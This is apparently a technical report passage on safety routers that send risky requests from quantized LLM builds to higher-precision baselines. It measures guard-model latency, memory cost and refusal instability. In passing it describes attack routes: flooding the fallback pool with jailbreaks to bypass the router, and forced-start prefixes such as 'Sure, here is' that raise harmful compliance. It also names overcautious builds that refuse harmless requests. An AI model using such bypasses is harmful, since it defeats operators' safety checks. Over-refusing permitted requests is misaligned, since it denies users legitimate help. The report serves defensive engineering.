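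A larger guard can be fast if it needs little computation for each request. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks Uber runs in production on its customer-facing agents. The guard is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It outputs one token that means allow or block. About 93% of its input is a fixed set of instructions, and the server reuses their key-value cache instead of processing them again.

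On one accelerator handling between 5 and 50 checks a second, the median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds. These figures exclude network time and the rest of the application.

Total model size was a poor guide to speed when Pal and colleagues compared candidate guards. Qwen3-30B-A3B had a median delay of 95 milliseconds, compared with 168 for Qwen2.5-7B. The fastest candidate, Qwen2.5-3B, took 81 milliseconds but wrongly blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests. Models that Uber accessed through other companies' APIs could not consistently meet its 100-millisecond target.

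### Running the check during prefill

A chat server can hide some or all of a prompt check by starting prefill at the same time. The user then waits only for whatever part of the check is left when prefill ends:

added delay = max(0, check time − prefill time).

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, running on an A800 data-centre GPU, produced its first token 104 milliseconds after receiving a 1,000-token prompt and 25 milliseconds after a 128-token one. If a 37.6-millisecond check ran in parallel with the prefill, it would add no delay for the long prompt and about 13 milliseconds for the short one. A 255-millisecond check would add about 150 and 230 milliseconds. These are best cases, because a guard that shares the GPU with the model would slow the prefill.

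If the check flags the prompt, the server discards the build's prefill and starts again on the baseline. This wastes little computation because the build has not generated any output yet.

Uber finishes its checks before starting the agent. Its agents can call tools and other software, so an agent that started early might act on a request before the guard rejected it. A chat model that only writes text does not have this problem if the server holds back the first token until the check is done.

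### Reading the model's own hidden states

A guard can avoid much of the computation a separate language model would need by reading what the serving model has already computed. ADTGuard does this with a module of about 15.6 million trainable parameters. At each token, it selects four layers, reads their hidden states, and updates its estimate of the reply's risk. The server releases each token only after the guard has scored it.

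Wei and colleagues measured the delay with a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token reply:

| Measure | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 103.5 ms | 127.2 ms |
| Time per output token | 18.8 ms | 21.1 ms |
| Whole reply | 19.32 s | 21.71 s |

The whole reply took 12.4% longer. The added delay averaged about 2.3 milliseconds per token and hardly changed when the prompt length varied from 128 to 2,048 tokens. The test ran one request at a time in an ordinary research library, without the optimisations of a serving program, so it is not direct evidence of the delay on a busy server.

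*PGuard* (2026), from the AAIG group at Alibaba, describes a similar guard for SGLang, a widely used serving program. The guard increased total time by 0.82% to 2.26% on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a much larger model. The simplest version, which scores each position separately, added less than 1.3%. Versions that also keep a summary of the earlier text added more but detected harmful content better on average.

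Much of the potential delay comes from waiting for the guard's scores rather than from the guard's arithmetic. If the server needs a score before it can give the GPU its next step, every request in the batch may stall. The Alibaba group kept the guard's working data on the GPU and copied the scores out while generation continued. Their guard can also update its summary at every token but calculate a score only at intervals. Scoring every tenth token removes about 90% of the scoring work.

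This shows that an operator can run this kind of guard inside a real serving program with little delay. PGuard is not necessarily five times more efficient than ADTGuard, because the same amount of guard work takes up a smaller percentage of a larger model's time, and the two groups used different software.

If the router scores the output every ten tokens, the server must either release up to nine unscored tokens or hold them back, which makes the text appear in bursts. The model in the ADTGuard test generates nine tokens in about 0.17 seconds.

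Checking every token also gives a guard many chances to raise a false alarm. In one test by Wei and colleagues, a guard trained to treat every token of a harmful reply as harmful flagged 137 of 467 safe replies, while one whose training targets rose gradually through the reply flagged 38. In a router, each false alarm sends an ordinary user's request to the slower baseline.

### Reading the reply as it grows

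A separate guard can check the text of a reply in sections. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, trained a 4-billion-parameter guard for this and compared three ways to schedule it. Let *N* be the number of tokens in the reply, *M* the number of sections, *D* the time per check and *v* the number of tokens that the model writes per second. Generation alone takes *N*/*v*, and the total times are

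check after completion = *N*/*v* + *D*

pause after each section = *N*/*v* + *MD*

overlap checks with generation = *N*/*v* + (*M* − 1)Δ + *D*, where Δ = max(0, *D* − *N*/(*Mv*)).

In the overlapped design, the guard checks one section while the model writes the next. Δ is the extra wait if the model finishes its section before the guard finishes checking. The final *D* comes from checking the last section, when the model has nothing left to write.

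The average reply had 160 tokens in 16 sections, and a check took 36 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues call the sections sentences, but their program also splits text at commas, so they average only ten tokens. At 50 tokens per second, each section takes 0.2 seconds to generate. The table gives the results, which exclude prefill time.

| Schedule | First text appears | Whole reply delivered |
|---|---|---|
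| No check | 0.02 s | 3.20 s |
| Check after completion | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| Pause after each section | 0.24 s | 3.78 s |
| Overlap checks with generation | 0.24 s | 3.24 s |

The check after completion and the overlapped checks finish at the same time, but the overlapped checks let the user start reading three seconds earlier. Longer replies widen this gap. For a 500-token reply, the first text would appear after about 10 seconds with the check after completion and after 0.24 seconds with the overlapped checks. Chat services typically aim to show the first token within 0.5 to 2 seconds, so a check after completion is too slow for all but short replies.

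For a voice assistant with a target of 0.2 seconds, even the first section arrives slightly late. The operator could shorten that section, but the guard would then have less text to evaluate.

Yu and colleagues calculated the added delay from replayed replies and the average time per check. They did not time a live server, where checks can queue and some take much longer than average.

### When a guard falls behind

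An overlapped guard keeps pace if it can check a section in no more time than the model takes to write one:

*D* ≤ *N*/(*Mv*).

With ten tokens per section and 36 milliseconds per check, the guard can keep up with at most 10/0.036, or about 278 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes a section in 31 milliseconds, so the guard falls behind by nearly 5 milliseconds each time. The formula gives a total added delay of 107 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues report 102.5, probably because they used unrounded inputs. Either delay is small compared with the 576 milliseconds that pausing for all 16 checks would add.

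Checking much shorter sections adds more delay. At 50 tokens per second, a new token arrives every 20 milliseconds, but the same guard takes 36 milliseconds per check. If it checked every token, it would add about 2.6 seconds over 160 tokens. Guards that score every token therefore usually read the serving model's hidden states instead of running a separate language model each time.

Quantization makes it harder for a guard to keep up, because a quantized build usually generates tokens faster than its baseline. In the llama.cpp measurements for Llama 3.1 8B, the F16 version generates ten tokens in about 345 milliseconds and the Q4_K_M build in about 139. A guard that took 255 milliseconds to check each batch of ten tokens would keep up with the baseline but fall behind the build. An operator should therefore test the guard at the build's speed.

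The guard also has to check all the replies the service is writing at once. If each reply grows by 50 tokens per second and the guard checks every ten-token section, each reply needs five checks a second. The highest rate in Uber's test, fifty checks a second, would therefore cover ten replies at once. At the same rate, a guard that checked only prompts could handle fifty new requests a second. The comparison is rough because a guard that reads growing replies has more new text to process on each check than one that mostly reads fixed instructions.

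Load affects the slowest checks most. When the load in Uber's test rose from 5 to 50 checks a second, the median time per check increased by only about 6 milliseconds. The 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of checks finished, rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds and passed Uber's 100-millisecond target at 30 checks a second. The accelerator was never more than 65% busy, so an operator who watched only the median or the utilisation would miss this slowdown.

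Running each check while the model writes the next section can hide the delay in these slow cases. At 50 tokens per second, a section takes 200 milliseconds to write, so a 104-millisecond check finishes before the next section does. The user still waits for the last check, because no section follows it. If checks block generation, the user waits for every check in full.

A router needs a separate rule for inputs that are too long for its guard to score. Uber limits its guard to 4,096 tokens and rejects longer inputs, which made up 2.1% of its production traffic. A router could instead send those requests to the safe baseline.

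### Agents that make many calls

An agent may call a language model dozens of times to complete one task, and a router that checks each call adds a small delay every time. Suppose a task takes 30 calls, one after another, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token reply. At the speeds in the ADTGuard test, the model alone would need about 59 seconds. The table shows how much time each kind of check would add, using the delays given above.

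| Check on each call | Added over 30 calls |
|---|---|
| Small prompt guard, 37.6 ms | 1.1 s |
| Uber's guard before and after each call, 25 ms per check | 1.5 s |
| ADTGuard on every token | 7.6 s |
| Llama Guard 2 on the prompt, 255 ms | 7.7 s |

The Uber row uses the median, so the real total would probably be higher. If the checks are independent, there is a 45% chance that at least one of the 60 falls in the slowest 1%.

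Uber avoids most of this by having its guard check only the user's request and the agent's final response. A router built this way would not check the steps in between, so it could not replace a bad one with the baseline's version.

Checking the output after completion is more reasonable for these intermediate steps than for chat. Nobody reads the text as it appears, so the only added delay is the time the check takes. The operator still has to run the check before the agent acts on the output, for example by sending an email.

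### Switching models after the reply has started

When a guard flags a reply partway through, the server loses the work the build has done. The ADTGuard measurements give a rough idea of the cost. Without the guard, Qwen3-8B takes 103.5 milliseconds to produce its first token and 18.8 for each one after that. A flag after 20 tokens therefore discards

103.5 + 19 × 18.8 = 461 milliseconds,

or about 0.46 seconds of work. With the guard's own delay included, it is about 0.53 seconds.

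The baseline then has to read the prompt from the beginning. It cannot use the build's key-value cache, because its weights are different and would produce different values. If the baseline reads at the same speed, that takes another 0.10 seconds, plus any time the request waits in the baseline's queue. The user would see the baseline's first token after about 0.6 seconds, which is acceptable for most chat services.

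The delay is longer on a slower machine. At llama.cpp's speeds for Llama 3.1 8B, the Q4_K_M build takes about 1.5 seconds to process a 1,000-token prompt and generate 20 tokens. The F16 baseline takes another 1.1 seconds to process the same prompt, which brings the total to 2.6 seconds, most of it spent processing the prompt twice. An operator of such a machine has more to gain from checking the prompt before the build starts.

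A guard can realistically flag a reply after twenty tokens. Yu and colleagues report the share of each reply that their guard read before flagging it and the number of tokens this saved. These figures imply that the guard flagged replies after an average of roughly 16 to 23 tokens on each of their five test sets. In the *PGuard* tests, the guard flagged 86.3% of the harmful replies it detected within the first tenth of the text.

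A guard trained only on complete replies tends to react later. Yu and colleagues trained one version of their guard on full conversations and another on partial replies as well. On the WildGuardTest test set, the first version caught 61% of harmful replies within the first two ten-token sections, and the second caught 89%. Among the replies they caught, the first flag came on average in section 8.9 for the first version and section 2.6 for the second, a difference of more than 60 tokens. An operator who uses an ordinary judge model on partial text should expect later fallbacks.

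Some replies become harmful only gradually. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a user asked for polite-sounding ridicule of someone's weight, and the guard first flagged the 236-token reply at token 105. Falling back at that point would discard about 2.1 seconds of work, and the server had already released 104 tokens, including four of the insults.

The server cannot take back text the user has already read. It can delete that text from the screen and show the baseline's reply instead, or it can hold back more text before releasing any, which delays the first word.

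The router should send the baseline only the original conversation, not the quantized build's partial reply. Asking the baseline to continue that reply would resemble Kaya's forced-start test, in which even 16-bit models gave harmful replies.

### What the guards do not measure

Delay is a good reason to avoid slow guards that hold up every request and, in a chat service, checks that wait until the reply is complete. It does not rule out per-request routing, because small prompt guards, guards that read hidden states, and checks that run while the reply is being generated can all be fast enough for chat. The main weakness of these methods as routers is that they score harmful content, or in Uber's case requests outside an agent's job, and do not measure the damage from quantization.

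A prompt guard gives a harmful request the same score whether the build would refuse it or answer it, so the router will send the slower baseline many requests that the build would have refused. This is safe but gains nothing. A harmful prompt that the guard misses goes to the build, even if the build has lost most of its refusals.

Scoring the reply is a more direct check for harmful output. A proper refusal should pass, and the guard flags the build only when it starts to produce something harmful. A weak baseline, such as Phi-2's, might produce something harmful too, so the operator should also check the baseline's reply and block it if it fails.

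A router could measure the difference directly by running both versions on every request and comparing their replies, but running the baseline every time would use the computation that quantization was supposed to save. Comparing only the first token would take less computation, but the baseline would still have to process every prompt, and replies with the same first token can diverge later.

If a guard reads hidden states, the operator should also measure its detection rate on the quantized build itself. Wei and colleagues trained and timed ADTGuard on 16-bit models, and a build's hidden states differ slightly from those of its original. Kadadekar found that quantization left the main refusal direction almost unchanged, so such a guard may still work on a build, but it depends on more than that one direction.

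None of these guards would detect a build that has become too cautious, as Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B did. A guard would score both the harmless request and the refusal as safe, so the router would not send the request to the baseline, which might have answered it. To catch this, a router would need a separate check for refusals of harmless requests.

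## What each router needs in memory, hardware and upkeep

A configuration-level router needs little more than its registry, while a per-request router must keep a scorer and the safe baseline running alongside the quantized model. On a single machine, the baseline takes up more memory than quantization saved. Operators with many servers can share one baseline across them, and some new formats store two precisions in one set of weights.

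### A table and a lookup

In the deployment Chimeraforge describes, the operator doesn't have to modify the serving program or run a separate scoring service. A release script can look up the model file in the registry by its checksum and start either the build or the baseline. If the file has no entry, the script should stop the release, because nobody has tested that configuration.

Testing requires the baseline only long enough to collect its replies, so an operator can rent a machine large enough to run it, save the replies and return the machine. The operator can reuse those replies to test later builds of the same model if the prompts and settings stay the same.

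An approved build runs alone. If a build fails its test, the operator loses the whole saving. Before accepting that loss, the operator can test an 8-bit build, which needs about half the baseline's memory. The builds with 8-bit weights tested so far refused about as often as the original models.

The per-configuration router is also easy to audit, because a reviewer checks only one registry entry for each running file. A per-request router that handles 100 requests a second makes 8.6 million decisions a day, so a reviewer can check only a sample.

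### The parts of a per-request router

Red Hat's *Intelligent inference request routing for large language models* (2025) describes the parts of the vLLM Semantic Router, an open-source router. A gateway intercepts each request and passes the prompt to a classifier built on BERT, a small language model that labels text. In the sample settings, the classifier runs on an ordinary processor, and the router acts on a label only if the classifier is at least 60% confident. Otherwise, the router sends the request to a default model. Red Hat's router chooses models by topic, but a safety router could use the same parts, with the safe baseline as the default.

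The scorer may need its own accelerator. The small prompt guard that Ahmed and colleagues tested has a 33-million-parameter embedding model, which takes up about 66 MB at 16 bits. Uber's guard has 30 billion parameters, and its weights need about 30 GB in the 8-bit form that Pal and colleagues deployed. That is about three quarters of the memory needed for a 70-billion-parameter build at 4.5 bits per weight, although several builds can share one guard.

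Someone also has to maintain the scorer's instructions. In tests by Pal and colleagues, a guard with only a general description of the agent approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. A list of permitted requests cut this to 9.9%, and one revision based on the guard's mistakes cut it to 4.7%. The list has to change whenever the agent gains a tool or a new function. Uber first runs a guard in shadow mode, where it scores live traffic without blocking anything. The operator of a safety router could do the same before paying for baseline capacity, to see how many requests the baseline would receive.

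The operator needs a policy for when the scorer crashes or times out:

- The build can answer unscored requests, which keeps the service running without the router's protection.
- The server can refuse them, which interrupts the service for everyone.
- The baseline can answer them, but only if it has enough capacity for all the traffic.

For agents that can take sensitive security actions, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers to block actions when review is unavailable. A chat service could reasonably keep answering with its quantized build for a few minutes if the build's refusal rate has fallen by 2 points, but refusing is safer if the rate has fallen by 50.

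The log should record each score, the threshold, the scorer's version and the model file that produced the answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an API that can retry a blocked request on another model and returns a record of every attempt. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that usage statistics will be wrong if developers count the model they requested instead of the one that answered. They also advise developers to check all code that builds requests, because the code behind a retry button may build its own request and leave out the fallback.

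These records also matter for safety testing. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute, records which model produced each reply when fallbacks are on, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. Without that information, a tester measuring refusals through a router could not tell the build's refusals from the baseline's.

### Memory for a 70-billion-parameter model

The weights of a model need

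memory in GB = billions of parameters × bits per weight / 8.

The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at 16 bits and about 39 GB at 4.5 bits, so quantization saves about 101 GB. Keeping the 16-bit baseline loaded for fallbacks brings the total to about 179 GB, which is about 39 GB more than running the baseline alone.

The extra weights also leave less memory for the key-value cache, so the server can handle fewer users at once. A model with the layout of Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each storing 2,048 values per token. At 16 bits per value, the cache takes 0.33 MB per token, or about 1.3 GB for a 4,000-token conversation. The table shows how many such conversations fit on an accelerator with 192 GB of memory, ignoring the scorer and other working memory.

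| Versions loaded | Weights | Left for the cache | Conversations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at 4.5 bits | 39 GB | 153 GB | 116 |
| 8-bit version at 8.5 bits | 74 GB | 118 GB | 89 |
| Baseline at 16 bits | 140 GB | 52 GB | 39 |
| Build and 8-bit version | 114 GB | 78 GB | 59 |
| Build and baseline | 179 GB | 13 GB | 9 |

With both the quantized build and the 16-bit baseline loaded, the machine can hold only 9 conversations, compared with 39 for the baseline alone. Users whose requests stay on the build still get faster replies, but quantization no longer saves memory. An 8-bit fallback is more practical, although serving everyone from the 8-bit version would leave room for 30 more conversations than loading it alongside the build, and would make the router unnecessary.

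For chat, the baseline has to stay in memory, because loading its 140 GB from disk when needed would take 28 seconds at 5 GB a second.

### Sharing one baseline among many builds

An operator who runs many copies of one build doesn't need a baseline beside each of them. A small pool of baseline copies can take the flagged requests from all the builds. The number needed is

baseline copies = flagged requests per second / requests per second that one copy can handle, rounded up.

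Suppose an operator has 20 copies of the 70-billion-parameter build, which together receive 100 requests a second. One copy of the baseline can handle four requests a second. The 20 copies of the build need 788 GB for their weights.

| Share of requests sent to the baseline | Baseline copies | Weights, builds and baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 928 GB |
| 5% | 2 | 1,068 GB |
| 10% | 3 | 1,208 GB |

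Putting a baseline beside every build would take 3,588 GB. Serving all the traffic from baselines would take at least 25 copies, or 3,500 GB. If 2% of the traffic goes to the baseline pool, the pool adds 18% to the memory for the builds, so the operator keeps most of the memory saved by quantization.

False alarms may determine the size of the pool. In tests by Pal and colleagues, the guard wrongly blocked about 3.7% of legitimate messages. At that rate, 100 legitimate requests a second would produce about 3.7 false alarms a second, which would use almost all the capacity of one baseline copy even with no harmful requests.

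Sharing also works only among builds of the same model, so an operator who serves one build each of twenty models would need twenty baselines.

Conversations can increase the load further. After a block, Anthropic sends later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, because the blocked text is still in the history and would probably trigger the classifier again. If an operator did the same, a flag on the second turn of a ten-turn chat would send nine requests to the baseline, which would also have to process the conversation so far. Bricken and colleagues say that writing text to a new model's cache normally costs 1.25 to 2 times the base input price, compared with 10% for text already in the cache. Anthropic discounts the fallback so that customers don't pay the difference, but an operator with its own hardware still has to do the extra processing.

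### What bursts do to the pool

Flagged requests arrive unevenly. If they arrived independently at an average of two a second, they would exceed the pool's capacity of four a second in about 5% of seconds, which would cause only short queues. A script that tries one jailbreak after another could cause much longer ones. If it added ten flagged requests a second for a minute, the baseline would receive 12 a second and answer four, so 480 would be waiting when the script stopped. A request flagged at that moment would wait two minutes, and the queue would take four minutes to clear.

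Adding servers usually takes too long to handle a burst of requests. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *NestedFP*, analysed a day of traffic from Microsoft's Azure language-model service. The rate varied between 31 and 98 requests a second within one minute, while automatic scaling typically works over minutes to hours.

The operator therefore needs a rule for when the pool is full. If the overflow went to the quantized build, an attacker could bypass the router by flooding the pool. Anthropic returns the original refusal when the fallback model is overloaded, and warns customers to reserve enough capacity for the refusals they expect. Per-user limits would stop one script from delaying everyone else. OpenAI lets developers attach an identifier to each end user, so it can suspend that user instead of the developer's whole organisation.

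### Two precisions in one set of weights

A server can avoid storing two full copies of a model if the bits of the low-precision version form part of the high-precision one. Lee and colleagues split each 16-bit weight into two 8-bit halves. The upper half is a usable FP8 number, so the server reads only that half in FP8 mode. In 16-bit mode, it reads both halves and reconstructs the original weight exactly. This works because most weights have a magnitude of at most 1.75, which leaves one bit of the 16-bit format unused. Three of the four models they examined met this condition in every layer. In the fourth, Phi-4, 8.75% of the layers did not, and those always run at 16 bits.

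For a model with 70 billion parameters, a combined version that can run in either FP8 or 16-bit mode takes 140 GB, while separate FP8 and 16-bit copies take 210 GB. The combined version's 16-bit mode was 3.9% slower on average than an ordinary 16-bit model, and its FP8 mode delivered up to 1.55 times as much text per second.

With this format, operators who already have room for the baseline need few extra resources to run a per-request router. However, it saves no memory compared with the baseline, and its faster mode uses eight-bit weights, at which studies have found little loss of refusals. Lee and colleagues designed the format to switch to FP8 when traffic is heavy. An operator who also used it for safety routing would have to keep flagged requests at 16 bits during a surge.

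*NestMSQ* (Kurz, Buschjäger and colleagues, 2026) puts a 4-bit version of a model inside an 8-bit one, which is closer to what most operators of quantized models need. Each stored integer is 16*C* + *R*, where *C* fits in four bits and *R* runs from 0 to 15. If *C* is 5 and *R* is 9, the 8-bit version uses the full stored integer, 89. The 4-bit version reads only *C* and uses 87.5, the middle of the range from 80 to 95. Both versions then multiply by the same scale.

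At this precision, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 70 GB. The 192 GB accelerator in the earlier example would have room for 93 conversations, compared with 59 when it holds separate 4-bit and 8-bit copies.

Kurz and colleagues tested the method on two models of 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy in each mode was within 1.3 points of a model quantized separately for that mode. With 16-bit activations and up to 16 tokens per step, the matrix multiplications ran at least 94% as fast as a standard program built for one precision. With 256 or more tokens, multiplications with 8-bit weights ran at only 60% to 73% of that program's speed. On maths problems answered one at a time, the 4-bit mode produced text 2.57 times as fast as the 16-bit original, and the 8-bit mode 1.61 times as fast. A request that moved to the 8-bit mode would therefore run at about 63% of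 the 4-bit speed.

The server that Kurz and colleagues built picks one mode for each step, and all the requests in that step share it. A safety router would have to run the whole batch at 8 bits or give flagged requests their own steps. Reusing the cache after a switch may also reduce accuracy. When Llama 3.1 8B processed long prompts with 4-bit weights and activations, it stayed 3.3 points less accurate than the original model even when it generated its answer with 8-bit weights. Processing the prompt at 8 bits removed the loss.

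Kurz and colleagues measured reasoning, maths, instruction following and work with long documents. An operator would still have to test refusal in both modes and record each mode as a separate configuration.

Other formats cover more precisions. *Any-Rate* (2026) describes one file that a server can read at 2 to 8 bits, so the same file could hold a small build and an 8-bit fallback. In *StagQ*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026) start with a 2-bit version and add one bit at a time, but they report results only at 2, 3 and 4 bits. A 4-bit version would be a poor safe baseline without its own refusal test.

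Some systems free the memory holding the extra bits when space runs short. Kurz and colleagues describe one, DPS, which drops from 16 bits to FP8 when the key-value cache fills up and uses the freed memory for more cache. A router that relied on the 16-bit mode as its baseline would lose it when the service was busiest.

### Phones and laptops

A user's own device often doesn't have enough memory for a per-request router with a local baseline. The F16 and Q4_K_M versions of Llama 3.1 8B together need about 19.5 GiB, based on llama.cpp's file sizes. A laptop with 16 GB of memory can run the Q4_K_M version comfortably but can't hold both. If the 4-bit version failed its test, the laptop could instead run the Q8_0 version, which needs about 8 GiB.

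The developer of an app can run that test before release and ship only an approved file. This is a configuration-level router, and it works without the developer seeing users' requests. It doesn't prevent a user from downloading a different build, and if the app offers different files for different phones, the developer has to test each one. *Any-Rate* points out that the memory and energy available on a device can also change while a model is running. An app that changed precision in response would need approval for every precision it might use.

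The device could run a small prompt scorer and send flagged requests to a baseline on a server. The user would then need a connection, and the prompts most likely to be sensitive would leave the device. If the app has to work offline or keep all text private, it can only block a flagged request or answer it with the local build.

### Models released only in 4 bits

Neither router has a higher-precision version to use if the developer releases a model only in 4-bit form, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.6. Converting the weights to 16 bits would make the file larger without adding any information.

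For such a model, the release is the baseline. An operator who serves it unchanged has no refusal loss to recover, even if the model answers many harmful requests. To refuse more of them, the operator would have to use a different model or a content filter. If the operator compresses the weights further, for example to 2 bits, both routers can fall back to the 4-bit release.

### What hosts disclose about precision

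Customers who rent access to an open model can sometimes choose its precision. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosting companies, includes the quantization format in some endpoint names, such as "deepinfra/fp8" and "baseten/fp4". A customer can select one of these endpoints and turn off substitutes, but requests then fail if that endpoint is down.

By default, OpenRouter balances requests across all available providers, ordered by price, so two requests for the same model could go to builds with different precisions. It warns that quantized models may perform worse on some prompts and lets customers filter providers by quantization level. OpenRouter's *Quantization* lists "unknown" as a possible value, so customers can't always find out the precision from the label.

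With this filter, a customer can apply a simple configuration-level rule, such as accepting only 16-bit hosts. It doesn't replace a registry of tested files, because the label "fp4" doesn't identify the conversion method or the exact file. A customer would have to test each endpoint and could not tell from the label if the host later replaced the file.

### Laboratories that send requests to another model

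Anthropic and OpenAI have documented per-request routing for safety, but their fallbacks are different models rather than higher-precision copies of the same one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers check every request to the Fable models. Flagged requests about biology or about developing frontier language models may go to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's reasoning and offers no fallback for them.

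The fallback models are less capable, and Anthropic's aim is to limit access to dangerous skills. Quantization presents the opposite problem, because the fallback is usually at least as capable as the quantized build and the operator wants it to refuse more. Anthropic's system is still evidence that a company can run a scorer and a fallback for every request in a large service.

Users also care about disclosure. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made its safeguards on frontier language-model development visible after AI researchers objected to them. Anthropic's apps now show a notice when the model changes and label the reply with the model that wrote it. An operator who routes between precisions could do the same, although attackers can then see which prompts the scorer catches.

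If a classifier stops a streamed reply partway through, Anthropic has the fallback model continue from the text already written. A router meant to restore refusals should instead start again from the user's request.

In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch individual messages on sensitive and emotional topics to a reasoning model or GPT-5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber tasks. Developers could see in their request logs which model had responded.

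For some later models, OpenAI holds the response while it runs additional checks and may let the user choose to retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. A high volume of risky requests can also trigger temporary checks on everything the account sends to the affected models, so the decision doesn't always depend on a single request. In its API for the most cyber-capable models, OpenAI returns an error or suspends access when it detects suspicious activity.

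None of this documentation describes a router that restores refusals lost to quantization. OpenRouter leaves the choice of precision to the customer and doesn't list refusal rates with its precision labels. Anthropic and OpenAI don't state the precision of their primary or fallback models. Some operators may keep private registries of tested builds or send flagged requests to 16-bit copies, but the public documentation covered here doesn't show how often they do so or what it costs them.

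## What a score taken once at deployment cannot see

A configuration-level router relies on a test that the operator runs before deployment, which measures refusal loss for one set of prompts under one set of server settings. If the requests or the settings change, the loss can change too. Moving to a different serving program has shifted safety scores by up to 25 points, while a new batch size typically changes well under 1% of labels.

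### An average depends on the mix of requests

The refusal loss is an average over the test prompts. If *s* is the share of harmful requests that belong to one kind, and *L* is the build's loss on that kind, then

expected loss = sum of *s* × *L* over all kinds.

By keyword count, the AWQ build of Llama 3.2 3B has a loss of −15 points on plain requests and 54 points on jailbreaks, so a single score for it can depend heavily on the mix of the two.

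| Jailbreaks as a share of harmful requests | Expected refusal loss (points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | −8 |
| 22% | 0 |
| 55%, as in the test set | 23 |
| 90% | 47 |

An operator can deal with this by setting a separate limit for each kind of request. With a 10-point limit on jailbreaks, this build fails whatever the mix of requests. The configuration-level router then has to replace it for all requests, including the harmless ones that make up most of a typical service's traffic.

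The measured effect of quantization can also depend on who writes the first words of a reply. Kaya's 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B gave more harmful replies when the test forced the opening words, but showed no significant shift (−2.3 points) when it began its own replies to 400 jailbreaks. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell by 10.3 points when it began its own replies, but by only 1.3 points when Kaya made it start with "Sure, here is". An operator whose service lets developers write the first words of a reply should test that case separately.

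An average score can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two Cloudflare models that choose an answer from a fixed list. On 31,275 questions, the Q4_K_M build of the larger model got only six fewer right than the original, but 436 answers had changed from right to wrong and about 430 from wrong to right. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern across 50 quantized models. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall scores stayed the same, and uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to switch than confident ones.

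Much of this is ordinary label churn, which is no reason to reject a build. Some users still get a worse answer than the original model would have given, and a configuration-level router can't help them because it doesn't route individual requests.

### Sampling temperature

Many safety tests run at temperature zero, where the model always picks the likeliest next token, but most chat services use a higher temperature.

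Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, varied quantization and temperature together. They ran nine models from six families at 16 bits, in 8-bit GPTQ and in 4-bit AWQ, at six temperatures from 0 to 1. This gave 161 configurations and about 322,000 responses, or 2,000 per configuration. A panel of six models judged the responses. The main measure was attack success, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer.

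Attack success stayed level or fell in the 4-bit builds of seven of the nine models. The clearest increase was in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest baseline and rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Prasad and Pal found much milder effects from AWQ than Kadadekar, who reported that every AWQ build's refusal rate, measured by keyword count, fell by at least 14 points. The two studies used different models and labelling methods. Prasad and Pal's result is a good argument against banning AWQ outright, but it doesn't show that any particular AWQ build is safe, since two of their nine models got worse.

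Sampling was a larger risk than quantization. At temperature 1, up to 53% of decisions were unstable in the vulnerable models, even where average attack success changed only modestly. Combining quantization with temperature did not systematically do more harm than the two separate effects added together. An index of this extra harm, where positive values mean the combination is worse, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045.

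Larsen's study, *The Instability of Safety* (2025), found the same kind of instability in unquantized models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Yet average compliance across the four models was lowest at temperature 1, possibly because the replies were less coherent. Temperature's effect on the average also depends on the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that Llama-based models were more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral-based models showed no discernible difference.

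Instability matters even when the average holds steady, because a user can ask again. If a model answers a harmful prompt with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one answer in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose two models each refuse 95% of the time. Model A always answers the same 5 prompts out of 100 and always refuses the rest. Model B has a 5% chance of answering any prompt on each try. After 20 tries at each prompt, A has answered 5 of them and B has answered about 64 at least once. A test that runs each prompt once gives both models about the same score.

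The remedy is to run each prompt several times at the service's temperature and record the share of prompts that the model refuses every time. With five runs, A would refuse 95 prompts every time and B about 77.

### Batches and restarts

Labels can change even at temperature zero. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when it processes more requests together, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on the order. If two words are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model writes.

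*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often batch size affects refusals. The first study ran the same prompts through three small models at different batch sizes. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases, compared with 0.14% for labels on exam-style questions.

Most of the difference that looked like a special weakness in refusals probably came from the scoring. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. Many of the others were reworded refusals. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, but this is approximate because one person did all the reading.

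A larger study of 15 models found no general tendency for safety labels to change more than other labels. Rates of change ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, with 159 changes towards refusal and 81 towards compliance.

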